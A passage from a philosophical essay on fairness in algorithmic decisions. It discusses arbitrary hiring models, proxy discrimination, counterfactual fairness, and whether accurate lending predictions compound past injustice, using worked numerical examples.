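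Gendler describes a related dilemma for people who reject racism but live in a society divided by race. If they know the base rates, the associations they form can distort how they see individuals, so that they might overlook the missing uniform. If they avoid learning the base rates, they remain ignorant of facts about their society. Either way, they lose knowledge or must work to control their associations. Gendler's point concerns human psychology. An association may influence perception before any reasoning begins, even though knowing a rate about a group never logically forces anyone to draw a conclusion about one member.

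A model does not face the dilemma in this form, because it can store the base rate and still learn, if its data include uniforms, that a man without one is not an attendant. Whether norms of belief apply to a model depends on the norm. A score of 0.95 in a database is not an attitude towards Franklin, so it is hard to see how the program could wrong him by believing something, though a judge or manager who reads the score can.

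But if only beliefs could wrong people, a company could remove the wrong by automating the decision so that nobody formed a belief, even though the rejected person would be no better off. Bolinger's version avoids this result because an institution that sets a threshold and acts on every score above it treats a claim about each person as settled, whether or not any employee believes it. The relevant norms for automated decisions are therefore those for accepting claims and acting on them, and they apply to the people who build and use the program.

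### One refusal, or the same refusal everywhere

A hiring program could reject a qualified applicant because of an accident in its training data. The philosopher Creel and the legal scholar Hellman give the example of records in which the few graduates of Williams College happened to be bad employees. A program trained on these records learns to reject Williams graduates, although the college has nothing to do with how well they would work.

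Creel and Hellman argue that a single employer who uses this program may wrong nobody. The rejection is arbitrary because it does not serve the employer's own aims, but an employer has no duty to applicants to pursue profit efficiently. Similarly, a manager who interviews only people with purple shoelaces is foolish rather than unjust. Creel and Hellman make exceptions for an employer that has promised to use certain criteria and for one that rejects people because of their race. Rejecting people for that reason is wrong even though it may serve the employer's aims.

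Creel and Hellman answer the objection that the employer should at least treat like cases alike by arguing that two applicants are alike only relative to a purpose. If the purpose is to find good workers, the complaint is again that the program does this badly. Their argument covers private employers and lenders that are free to choose their own criteria, but a public agency may owe people more.

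When every employer uses the same program, they all mistakenly reject the same people. Suppose that ten employers each reject 10% of qualified applicants by mistake. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same person is one in ten billion. If they use one program, all ten reject the same 10% of qualified applicants. The average qualified applicant receives one mistaken rejection in both cases, but with the shared program, one in ten receives ten and the rest receive none.

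Creel and Hellman hold that excluding someone from so much of working life needs a justification, and that there is none when the program is arbitrary. Even a program that serves employers well may not justify exclusion on this scale. Breaking up a monopoly might not help, because competing companies that train their programs on the same data can end up with the same mistakes. The usual fairness measures may also miss the problem. A program can have equal error rates for every race and sex and still reject the same individuals each time.

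Creel and Hellman propose that employers choose at random among models that perform about equally well. If two such models exist, only one of them rejects Alice, and ten employers each toss a coin to choose between them, the probability that all ten reject her is 1 in 1,024. Random choice creates no new jobs, and it fails if every available model has learned the same accidental pattern. A vendor or regulator with records from several employers would also first have to notice that they are all rejecting Alice, because each employer sees only its own decisions, in which she is one mistake among many.

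## Race, sex and the traits that stand in for them

Developers who want to prevent discrimination often start by removing race and sex from the data. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call the rule behind this fairness through unawareness. Under it, an algorithm is fair as long as it does not explicitly use a protected attribute, a trait such as race or sex whose use the law or morality restricts. The rule is easy to check, but COMPAS and the health-care software both met it for race, and critics still found racial bias in both.

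Unawareness fails when other features carry the same information as the omitted trait. In an invented city, groups A and B are the same size, and 10% of borrowers in A and 20% in B default on their loans. Nine-tenths of A live in the north and nine-tenths of B in the south, but where people live does not itself affect repayment. A lender that knows only the neighbourhood will find that 11% of borrowers default in the north and 19% in the south. If it uses these rates as risk scores, the average score is 11.8% in A and 18.2% in B, so 6.4 points of the ten-point gap between the groups remain. If the lender also learns which of two schools each borrower attended, and the schools divide the groups as sharply as the neighbourhoods do but are otherwise unrelated to them, the gap rises to 7.8 points. With enough such features, it would approach ten points even if the lender had no record of anyone's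 group.

Prince and Schwarcz (2020) argue in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* that proxy discrimination is virtually inevitable when a forbidden trait helps to predict the outcome and no permitted data capture the same information more directly. Banning obvious substitutes such as zip codes does little, because the learning method then finds less obvious ones. Johnson adds that these substitutes often improve predictions, so limiting a program's use of them may make it less accurate.

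### When leaving race out makes a price unfair

Removing race can also create unfairness. Kusner and colleagues imagine a car insurer that charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers prefer them. People of one race also prefer red cars, but they don't drive more aggressively or have more accidents than anyone else.

The following numbers are invented. Half the drivers in each group are calm and cost the insurer $200 a year each, and the other half are aggressive and cost $400 each. Calm drivers in group 2 score 1 for how much they like red cars. Being aggressive adds a point to the score, and so does belonging to group 1.

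| | Liking for red cars | Cost | Price based on liking alone | Price based on liking and group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, calm | 2 | $200 | $300 | $200 |
| Group 1, aggressive | 3 | $400 | $400 | $400 |
| Group 2, calm | 1 | $200 | $200 | $200 |
| Group 2, aggressive | 2 | $400 | $300 | $400 |

An insurer that does not know which group each driver belongs to cannot tell a calm driver in group 1 from an aggressive one in group 2, so it charges both $300. Drivers in group 1 then pay $350 on average and drivers in group 2 pay $250, although the average cost of insuring a driver is $300 in both groups. If the insurer knows each driver's group, it can subtract the extra point and charge every driver the right price.

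In the invented city, by contrast, a lender that used group membership would widen the gap between the groups. Whether including race helps therefore depends on why race is connected to the other facts. In the insurance example, race affects only people's taste in cars, while in the city it is connected with repayment.

### Checking for bias without the data

A developer who keeps race out of a model may still need data on race to test the model. Obermeyer and colleagues could compare Black and White patients with the same score only because the hospital had recorded race. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey, notes that developers cannot directly apply the usual group measures when this information is incomplete. A company that never asks about race protects its customers' privacy but makes any racial disparity in its decisions hard to find.

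A company can reduce this conflict by letting only auditors see the records of race, and keeping them from the model and the staff who make decisions. The EU's AI Act, in its original 2024 form, made a similar exception for developers of high-risk systems, who could process sensitive data such as ethnic origin if this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They had to restrict access to the data, delete it afterwards, and show that other data would not be enough.

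This separation is not enough for the insurer, which needs to know each driver's group to set the right price. Prince and Schwarcz propose, among other things, requiring companies to collect and disclose data on protected traits and to use statistical models that isolate what the permitted features predict by themselves. Estimating such a model generally requires data on the protected trait too.

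### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner and colleagues want a measure that accounts for why race is connected to other facts. They propose *counterfactual fairness*, under which a decision about a person is fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group.

The definition requires a causal model, which people often draw as a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. The insurance diagram has four points: group, aggressiveness, liking for red cars, and accidents. Group and aggressiveness each have an arrow to liking for red cars, and aggressiveness also has an arrow to accidents. There is no arrow from group to accidents.

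Let A be the protected attribute, X the other recorded features, U the background factors that nobody recorded, and Ŷ the prediction. Ŷ(A←a′) is the prediction the person would have received if A had been a′. The program is counterfactually fair if, for every possible prediction *y* and every alternative value a′,

P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′) = y | X = x, A = a).

Both sides describe the same person, who actually has features *x* and belongs to group *a*. For a driver in group 1 with a liking for red cars of 2, the calculation has three steps:

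1. Infer the background factors from the facts. Belonging to group 1 accounts for one point of the driver's liking, so the driver must be calm.
2. Change the group to 2 and leave the aggressiveness as it is.
3. Work out the consequences. The driver's liking for red cars would have been 1, and the price based on liking alone would have fallen from $300 to $200.

That price therefore fails the test. The price based on both facts passes, because it is $200 whichever group the driver belongs to.

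The second step changes the group but allows its effects to change as well. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* describes a different test, which keeps all the person's other attributes the same. The result here is the opposite. If the driver's liking stays at 2 when the group changes, the price based on liking alone remains $300 and passes, while the price based on both facts rises from $200 to $400 and fails. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) argues more generally that the definition has no clear meaning until people choose which alternative worlds to compare with the actual one.

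Kusner and colleagues tried the idea on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools. They wanted to predict first-year grades from race, sex, college grades and scores on the law school entrance exam. They believed that race and sex influenced both college grades and exam scores, so they could not use either without adjustment.

One solution predicts each student's exam score and college grades from race and sex alone, then uses only the differences between the actual and predicted results. Suppose the average exam score is 30 in one group and 35 in another. The model treats a 34 from the first group and a 39 from the second as equal, because both are four points above their group's average. Another solution assumes that a hidden quantity, "knowledge", influences all the grades and is independent of race and sex. It estimates this quantity for each student.

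| Model | Typical error (root mean squared) |
|---|---|
| All features | 0.873 |
| Without race and sex | 0.894 |
| Differences from predicted scores | 0.918 |
| Estimated knowledge | 0.929 |

The fair models were therefore about 5% and 6% less accurate than the model with all the features. Kusner and colleagues also tested the first two models on artificial students whose race or sex they had changed. Changing race altered both models' predictions, but changing sex made little difference. However, they created these students with their own causal model, so the test could not show whether that model was right. They acknowledge that assumptions like those in their model are generally impossible to refute, even with experimental data.

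Assuming that knowledge is independent of race also decides a moral question in advance, because it attributes every average difference between the groups to race and its effects, and none to anything an applicant could claim credit for. In the example, two students who both score 34 receive different predictions if they belong to different groups. A critic could call this *disparate treatment*, the US legal term for treating people differently because of a protected attribute. A US university that used the model to choose students would find it particularly hard to defend, because in 2023 the Supreme Court rejected the use of race in admissions.

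Predictive parity and equal error rates conflict when base rates differ, but Kusner and colleagues think their approach makes this conflict irrelevant. In their view, base rates differ because race influences the outcome, so a fair program should predict only the part of the outcome that race does not influence. The resulting scores are independent of race, so any threshold flags the same share of each group. This avoids the conflict by changing what the program predicts. A bank that followed the advice would still lose money on loans that people failed to repay, and somebody would have to decide who should bear the loss.

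### Can sex change while everything else stays the same?

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that causal diagrams of this kind misrepresent what sex and race are. Their main example is a study of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women, but within departments women were admitted at about the same rate as men or a slightly higher one. Women were more likely to apply to departments with few places for the number of applicants.

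Two hypothetical departments can reproduce these figures. One admits 60% of its applicants and the other 20%, regardless of sex. If 60% of men and 37.5% of women apply to the first department and the rest apply to the second, 44% of men and 35% of women are admitted overall.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed the theory behind these diagrams, draws the case with arrows from sex to department, from department to admission, and directly from sex to admission. He treats the direct effect of sex on admission as the intentional discrimination. To measure it, one imagines that everybody applies to mathematics and compares the results when the form is marked "male" and when it is marked "female". In the invented departments this effect is zero, and the whole nine-point gap comes through the choice of department.

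Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection has roughly this form:

1. A diagram can separate the direct effect of sex from its indirect effects only if one can change what each arrow represents without changing the others. This requirement is called modularity.
2. Modularity requires sex and its supposed effects to be distinct things.
3. Some of these supposed effects are part of what sex is as a social category. In present society, for example, mathematics is "a male-y thing".
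4. So one cannot change them one at a time and assume that sex still means what it did.

They explain the third premise with religion. Attending Sunday Mass and believing in the resurrection help to make Catholicism what it is, yet a diagram might show them as effects of being Catholic. If every Catholic gave up Mass and attended a synagogue on Saturdays, it would be strange to assume that "Catholic" still meant the same thing and that being Catholic still had all its other effects. The relation between Catholicism and the Mass is *constitutive*, like the relation between a water molecule and its atoms. We can't learn how water behaves with less hydrogen by removing a hydrogen atom, because what remains is no longer water.

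Hu and Kohler-Hausmann claim that a category such as "Catholic" or "woman" gets its meaning from practices across a whole society. They accept that a particular Catholic may not go to Mass, just as a particular woman may study mathematics. They propose drawing diagrams of what constitutes a category and then asking how its meaning would change if some of those practices were different. On their view, people need such an account before they can argue about which treatment of a group is wrongful.

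The third premise is the hardest to establish. When universities stopped excluding women, women's lives changed, but people could still identify who the women were. This suggests that no single association is essential to the category. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann can reply that sex still acquired a different social meaning and different effects, which is enough to make the old calculations unreliable. But on this reply, the problem is one of degree. If five more women apply to one mathematics department, the meaning of sex hardly changes, and a diagram might predict the result well.

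The objection is therefore stronger against some questions than others. An admissions office can ask whether it would have accepted the same application if the form had said "male". Counterfactual fairness for law students requires knowing what exam score a Black student would have had if she had been white. That depends on whether she would have had the same parents, neighbourhood and school, and on how teachers would have treated her. If those facts are part of what race is in the United States, there may be no version of her life in which only her race is different.

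### Changing a name on an application

Many experiments on discrimination avoid these questions. Researchers send employers matching job applications under different names, some more common among Black people and others among white people, and count the replies. Weinberger, in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, points out that such an experiment changes a *signal* of race, not race itself. The researchers change only what the employer reads, so nobody has to imagine an applicant growing up as a member of another race.

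Weinberger wants to keep a causal test because discrimination is partly a causal idea. According to a preprint of Weinberger's article *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race*, a claim that someone suffered racial discrimination entails that race "made a difference to how she was treated". Kusner and colleagues take a similar view of name experiments, describing them as changing the perception of race.

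This answers Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection for many individual decisions, but not completely. A name may also suggest an applicant's class, age or religion. If an employer rejects an applicant because the name suggests a poor neighbourhood, whether the name acted as a signal of race depends on whether the experiment is meant to detect discrimination that works through the association between race and poverty. Weinberger accepts that what counts as a signal of race is a sociological and normative question as well as a causal one. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think that most interpretations of these experiments make the mistake they describe.

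An auditor can easily run the same kind of test on a hiring program by changing the college on an application from a women's college to a mixed one and checking whether the score rises. But the program does not perceive the applicant's sex, so a higher score shows only that the college made a difference. To call this sex discrimination, the auditor also needs a reason to treat the college's name as a stand-in for sex.

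### When does one trait stand in for another?

A trait that stands in for another is a *proxy*. Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, considers someone who uses a trait P to pick out people with some outcome T, and asks when P is a proxy for a protected trait S. For example, P might be zip code, T repaying a loan, and S race. Johnson calls this conceptual question the "hard proxy problem", to distinguish it from the practical problem of keeping proxies out of a program. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* observes that every proposed solution to the practical problem relies on an assumption about how race and its proxies are related.

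Hellman uses two main test cases. In Facebook Group, the law forbids life insurers to use genetic information, and an insurer's program charges more to members of an online support group for a genetic disease. This ban is imaginary. Prince and Schwarcz note that the actual US federal ban covers health insurers and employers, while state rules for life insurers vary. In Unintentional Redlining, a bank's program has no data on race but uses zip codes to predict repayment, and it therefore turns down a disproportionate number of Black and Latino borrowers. "Redlining" originally meant deliberately refusing to serve mainly Black areas.

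In a third case, a hiring program learns that past graduates of certain women's colleges did badly as software engineers, and lowers the scores of applicants from those colleges.

By the simplest definition, P is a proxy for S if the two are strongly correlated. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, add that the correlated part of the model must also influence its output, which gives engineers something definite to search for. But correlation can be strong in one direction and weak in the other. Suppose 500 of 1,000 applicants are women, and 20 of those women attended a women's college. Every applicant from such a college is a woman, yet only 4% of the women attended one. The definition has to specify which figure matters and how high it must be.

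**Predictive power.** Prince and Schwarcz look at why P helps to predict T. In their original version of the Facebook case, the group campaigns for better access for African Americans to tests for gene variants that raise cancer risk. Membership predicts insurance claims because members are more likely to have these variants in their families. Among people with the same genetic risk, membership would probably not help to predict claims, so it is a proxy for genetic information. Among people of the same race, membership would predict claims just as well, so it is probably not a proxy for race, even though the higher prices fall mainly on Black customers.

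Hellman and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describe this theory as requiring P to predict T *only* because P correlates with S. Prince and Schwarcz write "at least in part", and the difference matters for zip codes. The next table compares the invented city from the start of this section with a second one, where living in the south makes default more likely in both groups. In both cities, nine-tenths of A live in the north and nine-tenths of B in the south.

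| Default rate | First city: north | First city: south | Second city: north | Second city: south |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10% | 10% | 10% | 14% |
| Group B | 20% | 20% | 16% | 20% |
| Everyone | 11% | 19% | 10.6% | 19.4% |

In the first city, the eight-point difference between the neighbourhoods disappears when members of the same group are compared, so the neighbourhood is a proxy under either wording. In the second city, 4 of the 8.8 points remain, so the neighbourhood is a proxy if only some of its predictive power must come from group membership, but not if all of it must. Hellman rejects the theory partly because it fails to count zip codes as a proxy for race. That criticism applies to the stricter wording, so it does not refute what Prince and Schwarcz wrote.

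The looser wording would count a great many features as proxies, because many get a little of their predictive power from race. Whether a feature counts would also depend on what else the lender records. If income and wealth data captured everything race could add, the zip code would no longer count as a proxy, because none of its remaining predictive power would come from race.

**A history of discrimination.** Hellman once proposed, and then criticized, the idea that P is a proxy for S when past injustice explains why they correlate. Johnson's 2025 article *The Hard Proxy Problem* defends a related theory. As Hellman reports it, a feature is a proxy if it picks out the people it does because of a chain of causes that began with discrimination against the protected group. P and S need not be correlated today. The abstract of an earlier talk by Johnson, in York University's YFile, connects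 this with the theory in philosophy of mind that what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings. Similarly, a program could make decisions "about" race without containing the word or anything that currently matches race.

Johnson's theory explains why zip codes seem suspicious, since housing discrimination helped determine who lives where. It explains the Facebook group less well, because sick people and their families would want to meet online even if nobody had ever discriminated against them. The theory may also count too many traits as proxies. If past discrimination helps explain who has a low income, then income is a proxy for race, and savings and home ownership may be too, which would leave a lender with little to use.

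**Intention.** The last answer is that P is a proxy for S only if someone chose P to pick out people with S. The leading US case is *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979). Massachusetts gave veterans a lifetime preference for civil service jobs at a time when 97.7% of veterans were men, because the armed forces had excluded women from most positions. The Supreme Court held that the preference was sex discrimination only if the legislature had adopted it "because of" its effect on women, not merely "in spite of" it. The court also pointed out that non-veterans included men as well as women.

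Veteran status would probably be a proxy for sex on Johnson's theory, since discrimination in the armed forces explains who the veterans were, but it was not one on the court's view. If a proxy requires intention, programs that learn from data will almost never use proxies, because nobody tells them to look for women or Black borrowers.

The law does not have to require intention. In *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024) argue that an algorithm can commit direct discrimination, the rough EU counterpart of disparate treatment, by using a proxy for a protected trait. They propose two tests: whether the model can act on such a proxy, and whether it actually does.

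The table applies the answers to the three cases, with both wordings of the predictive theory.

| P is a proxy for S if … | Facebook Group | Unintentional Redlining | Women's colleges |
|---|---|---|---|
| P and S are strongly correlated | Depends on how many members carry the gene | Depends on how segregated the area is | Yes, if most people with P must have S; no, if most people with S must have P |
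| P predicts T only because of S | Yes | No | Yes, if the colleges' teaching makes no difference |
| P predicts T partly because of S | Yes | Yes, if race adds to what the permitted data predict | Yes, if sex explains some of the graduates' results |
| Past discrimination explains whom P picks out | No | Yes | Probably, since women's colleges arose when others refused women |
| Someone chose P to pick out people with S | No | No | No |

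### What the word is for

Hellman thinks all of these answers describe ways people really use the word "proxy", and that no further fact about proxies could show which is correct. Johnson tests theories partly by asking whether a use of a feature feels morally dubious. To Hellman, this suggests that even Johnson's theory may be about when people should treat the use of P as though it were the use of S, which is a moral question.

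Hellman compares proxies in discrimination with proxies in voting. If Sarah cannot attend a club meeting, she may sign a form that lets Paul vote for her. Paul is her proxy because she chose him, whether or not he resembles her. Suppose instead that the rules let the club's president choose who votes in Sarah's place, and give Sarah no say in how that person votes. The rules might call this person her proxy, but if voting is supposed to let members decide for themselves, the club should not count the vote as hers. What makes someone a proper proxy depends on what voting is for. Hellman argues that, similarly, which traits are proxies for race depends on what discrimination is and why the law protects race.

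There are two main views of what discrimination is. On the first, discriminating by race means treating race as a *reason*, while on the second it means that race *caused* the worse treatment. The views differ in the case of Jack, a hypothetical employer who sincerely thinks race is irrelevant to hiring but unconsciously judges Jamal less qualified because Jamal is Black, and so hires Jane. Jack has discriminated by race only on the second view. The first view implies that only a deliberately chosen feature can be a proxy. The second leaves every theory in the table possible and excludes only features with no causal connection to the protected trait.

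Hellman accepts the causal view, and holds that the law protects race and sex because treating people differently on these grounds is especially likely to demean them. So a feature is a proxy for race or sex if using it expresses something similar to using race or sex itself. Rejecting graduates of a well-known women's college expresses much the same thing as rejecting women, so the college is a proxy for sex. Zip codes are less clear, but they may be a proxy for race in lending because people associate lending by zip code with racial exclusion.

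This account has trouble with the hidden substitutes that worry Prince and Schwarcz. Suppose a program identifies women with 99% accuracy from when people shop and how their phones are set up. Nobody would see a rule about these features as an insult to women, so on Hellman's account they are probably not a proxy for sex, even though the program rejects nearly the same people as one that used sex openly. Hellman could answer that the harm to women is a separate objection. But then a company could escape the stricter rules for disparate treatment by using a model too complicated for anyone to understand.

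Such features may also not be separate from race or sex at all. Hu holds that some of the correlations programs find are part of what it is to be Black in a particular society. If so, a program that uses them is using race itself. Hellman replies that people often don't need to settle this. If an employer refuses to hire anyone who uses a wheelchair, it makes no practical difference whether wheelchair use is a proxy for disability or part of it, provided the law treats both the same way. This reply works only where the two descriptions lead to the same verdict. A feature that is part of race on Hu's view might not express anything demeaning, and Hellman concedes that some such disputes will remain.

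### A moral problem or an ambiguous word?

A more modest conclusion from the table would be that "proxy" has several meanings, and that people who disagree about zip codes are using different ones. If so, they could end the argument by using a different word for each meaning.

This would settle part of the dispute. People could agree that in the second city 4.8 of the 8.8 points disappear when we compare members of the same group, that housing discrimination explains where people live, and that nobody at the bank intended to exclude anyone. Statistics can establish the first fact and historical evidence the second, so neither is a moral judgment. But a regulator who knew all three would still have to decide whether the bank may use zip codes. People could disagree about that without using the word "proxy", so their disagreement would not be merely verbal.

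The same test applies to Hellman's question about what discrimination is. People who disagree about Jack can agree about what he consciously believed and what influenced him. They could use one word for treating race as a reason and another for being influenced by it. They would still have to decide whether Jamal should have a legal claim against Jack. That depends on why the law protects people from racial discrimination, so Hellman's two questions are less separate than they seem.

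Johnson could still be right that history determines, as a matter of fact, what a program's decisions are about. The theory would then be a discovery about proxies and not just an account of one of several meanings of "proxy". But it would not show that a lender must stop using every feature that is about race in this sense, because some of those features may also identify people who cannot afford a loan.

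Agreement on the facts does not settle a current dispute over university admissions. Suppose a college favours applicants whose parents did not attend university, in order to admit more Black and Latino students. Hellman quotes a memorandum of July 29, 2025, in which the US Attorney General, Pam Bondi, told recipients of federal money that neutral criteria acting as proxies are unlawful if "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" by protected characteristics. The memorandum's examples include "lived experience" and targeting by geography. Under this guidance, the college's preference would be unlawful because of its purpose. Hellman thinks the preference is not a proxy in the sense that matters, because favouring these applicants does not demean anyone, as favouring a race might. Legal scholars disagree about whether colleges may use neutral criteria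 for this purpose.

Bondi and Hellman could agree about whom the college admits and why. The guidance covers the college's preference because someone chose it with race in mind, but it doesn't cover the bank's program that learns to reject Black borrowers by their zip codes, as long as nobody intended it to.

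## Accurate predictions about an unjust society

A bank that bases loan decisions on zip codes may be suspected of using them as a proxy for race. It could avoid this by looking only at income and savings, which bear directly on whether someone can repay. Suppose that it also measures both correctly, has good records on every group and predicts defaults as well as anyone could. This is the hardest case for the technical thesis, because engineers have no defect to repair, yet the bank may still turn down many more people from one group because past discrimination has left them with less income and savings.

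According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the average Black American has less wealth and income than the average white American. In a hypothetical example, a bank earns $1,000 on each repaid loan and loses $9,000 on each default, so it breaks even when 10% of borrowers default. It has 100 applicants from each of two groups.

| | Default rate | Bank's average result per loan | Applicants in group A | Applicants in group B |
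|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, savings | 4% | +$600 | 60 | 25 |
| High income, no savings | 8% | +$200 | 20 | 25 |
| Low income, savings | 12% | −$200 | 10 | 10 |
| Low income, no savings | 24% | −$1,400 | 10 | 40 |

The default rates are the same in both groups, and the bank knows them. It lends to everyone with a high income: 80 applicants from A and 50 from B. Suppose that employers have long discriminated against B, and that B's incomes and savings would otherwise match A's. Without this discrimination, the bank would have refused 20 people in B instead of 50, so 30 of the refusals result from it. More data would only confirm the four default rates the bank already knows.

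### Does the bank carry the wrong forward?

Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, separates injustice that makes data inaccurate, as when police watch one group more closely and arrests misstate its crime, from injustice that changes the facts which the data then correctly record. Hellman's example of the latter is Darnell, who earns less than he should because employers discriminated against him, and who now wants a loan to buy a house. The argument about him runs roughly as follows:

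1. Someone compounds an injustice by taking it, or its immediate effects, as a reason for an action that makes the victim's situation worse.
2. If an action would compound an injustice, that is a moral reason against it.
3. A lender that refuses Darnell because of his low income acts on an effect of discrimination, and adds the loss of a house to the loss of pay.
4. So the lender has a moral reason not to refuse him, even if it has predicted his risk correctly.

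Switching to other features may not help. Hellman imagines the lender replacing income with credit history, health and marital status, and points out that discrimination may have affected all of these too.

The refusal makes Darnell worse off. It is harder to say whether the lender involves itself in the earlier wrong or merely responds to the facts it finds. Hellman's clearest case of involvement is a life insurer that charges Amy more because her partner's abuse makes her more likely to be killed. The insurer uses the abuse itself to set the price. Darnell's bank has no interest in discrimination, and would ask about income even in a perfectly just society.

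Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, argues that it matters whether a criterion's usefulness depends on injustice. An insurer that profits from knowing about abuse may seem to accept the abuse as just another fact of business. Using a criterion that would be equally useful without any injustice doesn't give that impression. Eidelson also imagines a prison that releases people early if a personality test shows a low risk of violence, and a prisoner who scores badly because he was abused as a child. In Eidelson's view, the state owes him what it owes any other prisoner who is equally dangerous, equally badly off and equally responsible for his situation.

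Hellman replies with the similar case of Aliyah, whom an employer rejects because her underfunded school taught her too little. The employer chose which skills to require and how much to weigh them, knowing that some applicants had been denied a fair education. Hellman therefore holds the employer partly responsible for deepening the injustice, though less responsible than the state.

But Hellman does not extend this responsibility to everyone who makes a victim worse off. According to Eidelson, Hellman allows a business to open beside a competitor weakened by a robbery, provided that the robbery and its effects are not the reason for opening. Eidelson then imagines a company that opens wherever it finds unserved customers. In this case the robbery has left customers unserved, so the company acts on an effect of the crime, yet it does not seem to wrong the robbed shopkeeper. If so, acting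 on an effect of an injustice does not always make someone a party to it.

Perhaps Darnell's case is troubling simply because he is already badly off through no fault of his own. Eidelson thinks this explains part of the intuition, and Lippert-Rasmussen's *Is there a duty not to compound injustice?* proposes a duty not to cause additional harm to people who are unjustly worse off. A hypothetical case tests Eidelson's suggestion. A wealthy surgeon lost one promotion to discrimination and now earns just less than a bank requires for a second home. The surgeon has a serious complaint against the hospital, but hardly any against the bank. This counts against Hellman's principle as a complete explanation, because the bank would compound an injustice in both cases. Hellman could answer that the reason not to refuse the surgeon is merely weaker, since less is at stake.

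### How strong is the reason?

Hellman claims only that the lender has a reason, which other reasons can outweigh. For example, someone may leave an abusive partner even if the partner is abusive because of being abused as a child. Hellman accepts that in lending and hiring the principle may help only people who fall just short of the standard.

At the invented bank, ten applicants in B have low incomes but some savings. Lending to all ten would cost the bank $2,000 on average, compared with the $20,000 it earns from the people in B it already accepts. Lending to the 40 with neither high incomes nor savings would cost $56,000. About ten of them would default, and some might lose their homes. Hellman's principle could justify the first ten loans, but it would have to be very strong to justify the other 40 loans.

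The bank also doesn't know whose low income results from discrimination. Hellman replies that good evidence of a connection is enough, and that the reason is weaker when the connection is less likely. In the example, 30 of B's 50 refusals result from discrimination, so the reason applies to each refusal with a probability of about 60%.

Competition is another obstacle. An insurer that charged Amy the ordinary price might lose customers to rivals that did not, so Hellman suggests that a law may be needed to let insurers do the right thing. Hellman cites a count of 42 US states that ban at least some insurance discrimination against victims of domestic violence.

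### Inequality that follows racial lines

Eidelson agrees that accurate predictions can be objectionable, but bases the objection on their consequences. Inequality does extra damage when it follows a visible trait such as race. If employers learn that few members of a group have a certain skill, they may stop considering its members, who then have less reason to acquire the skill. Segregation adds to the harm, because people whose friends and neighbours are also poor have fewer contacts who could help them find work. People who look down on the group may also blame it for its poverty instead of helping. Choosing the applicants who would perform best tends to preserve this pattern, because past disadvantages affect present performance.

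This objection would be just as strong if the racial pattern had arisen without any past injustice. It also covers cases that Hellman's principle misses, such as a minimum height for prison guards, which excludes more women than men although no past wrong made women shorter.

Because Eidelson's objection concerns consequences, it can also favour the bank. If looser criteria led to many foreclosures in B and so widened the inequality they were supposed to reduce, Eidelson would prefer the original criteria. The theory also gives Darnell no special claim of his own. A white applicant with the same income and bad luck may get no help, because helping him would not change the racial pattern. Eidelson accepts this, but the theory leaves out the main complaint of anyone who thinks that the bank wrongs Darnell personally.

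Neither theory requires the bank to falsify its estimates. Eidelson cites Kleinberg and colleagues, who advise keeping the best available predictions and changing how one uses them, for instance by setting a different threshold for each group. US law may treat separate thresholds as disparate treatment. If the bank instead accepted a 12% risk from everyone, it would lend to 90 people in A and 60 in B. Ten more people in B would get loans, but the gap between the groups would still be 30.

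### When a model predicts less well for the disadvantaged

Lazar and Stone object to models that predict less well for a disadvantaged group than they reasonably could. Their reason in *On the Site of Predictive Justice* (2023) is historical. People who build models and instruments often treat the better-off as normal and design for them, so these tools work less well for everyone else and help keep them at a disadvantage. Lazar and Stone call their view "situated" because it depends on such facts about a particular society. An equal gap in accuracy between Hedden's two rooms of coins might be a harmless statistical accident. Lazar and Stone also think the injustice is worse when a powerful organization endorses the model.

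This gives the invented bank a reason to look for better evidence. Suppose it starts to record rent payments and finds that half of the applicants with low incomes and no savings always pay their rent on time. That half defaults at a rate of 8% and the other half at 40%, which averages to the old rate of 24%. The bank can now lend profitably to 20 more people in B and five more in A, and the gap falls from 30 to 15. If the bank had never looked for this evidence because most of its customers in A own their homes, Lazar and Stone would have grounds to call the old model unjust.

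The technical repair helps people whom the old model misjudged, but not the 20 applicants in B with a 40% risk. If they fell behind on rent because of discrimination, better prediction only gives the bank a stronger reason to refuse them.

### The case for leaving redress to public policy

One can accept all these facts and still hold that developers owe people nothing but good predictions, a position Lazar and Stone call "minimalist". On this view, the employers, not the bank, wronged Darnell, so it is unclear why the bank or its other customers should pay. A government can spread the cost over all taxpayers and compensate people who never apply for a loan. Unlike engineers, it also has a mandate to decide what a just distribution is. Lazar and Stone share this last concern, and warn that developers who adjust models to bring about their own idea of a just society may bypass the democratic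 process.

Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, similarly distinguishes fair procedures from just distributions. Hinsch considers a procedure non-discriminatory if its predictions are equally reliable for each group. The invented bank comes close to this standard, since 95% of the borrowers it originally accepts in A repay, and 94% of those in B. But Hinsch adds separate requirements of distributive justice for selecting people, so a bank could meet the procedural standard and still act unjustly. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach deny that the procedure itself is fair. They argue that in an unjust society, algorithms left to themselves have too crude a model of which cases are alike, so the bank may fail to distinguish Darnell from someone who wasted every opportunity.

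The minimalist position is most convincing where a government compensates people like Darnell. Otherwise, he bears the burden while the bank waits for a policy that may never come. The position also doesn't exempt lenders from regulation, because a legislature might decide that the best policy is to change how banks lend.

### Predictions that change what they predict

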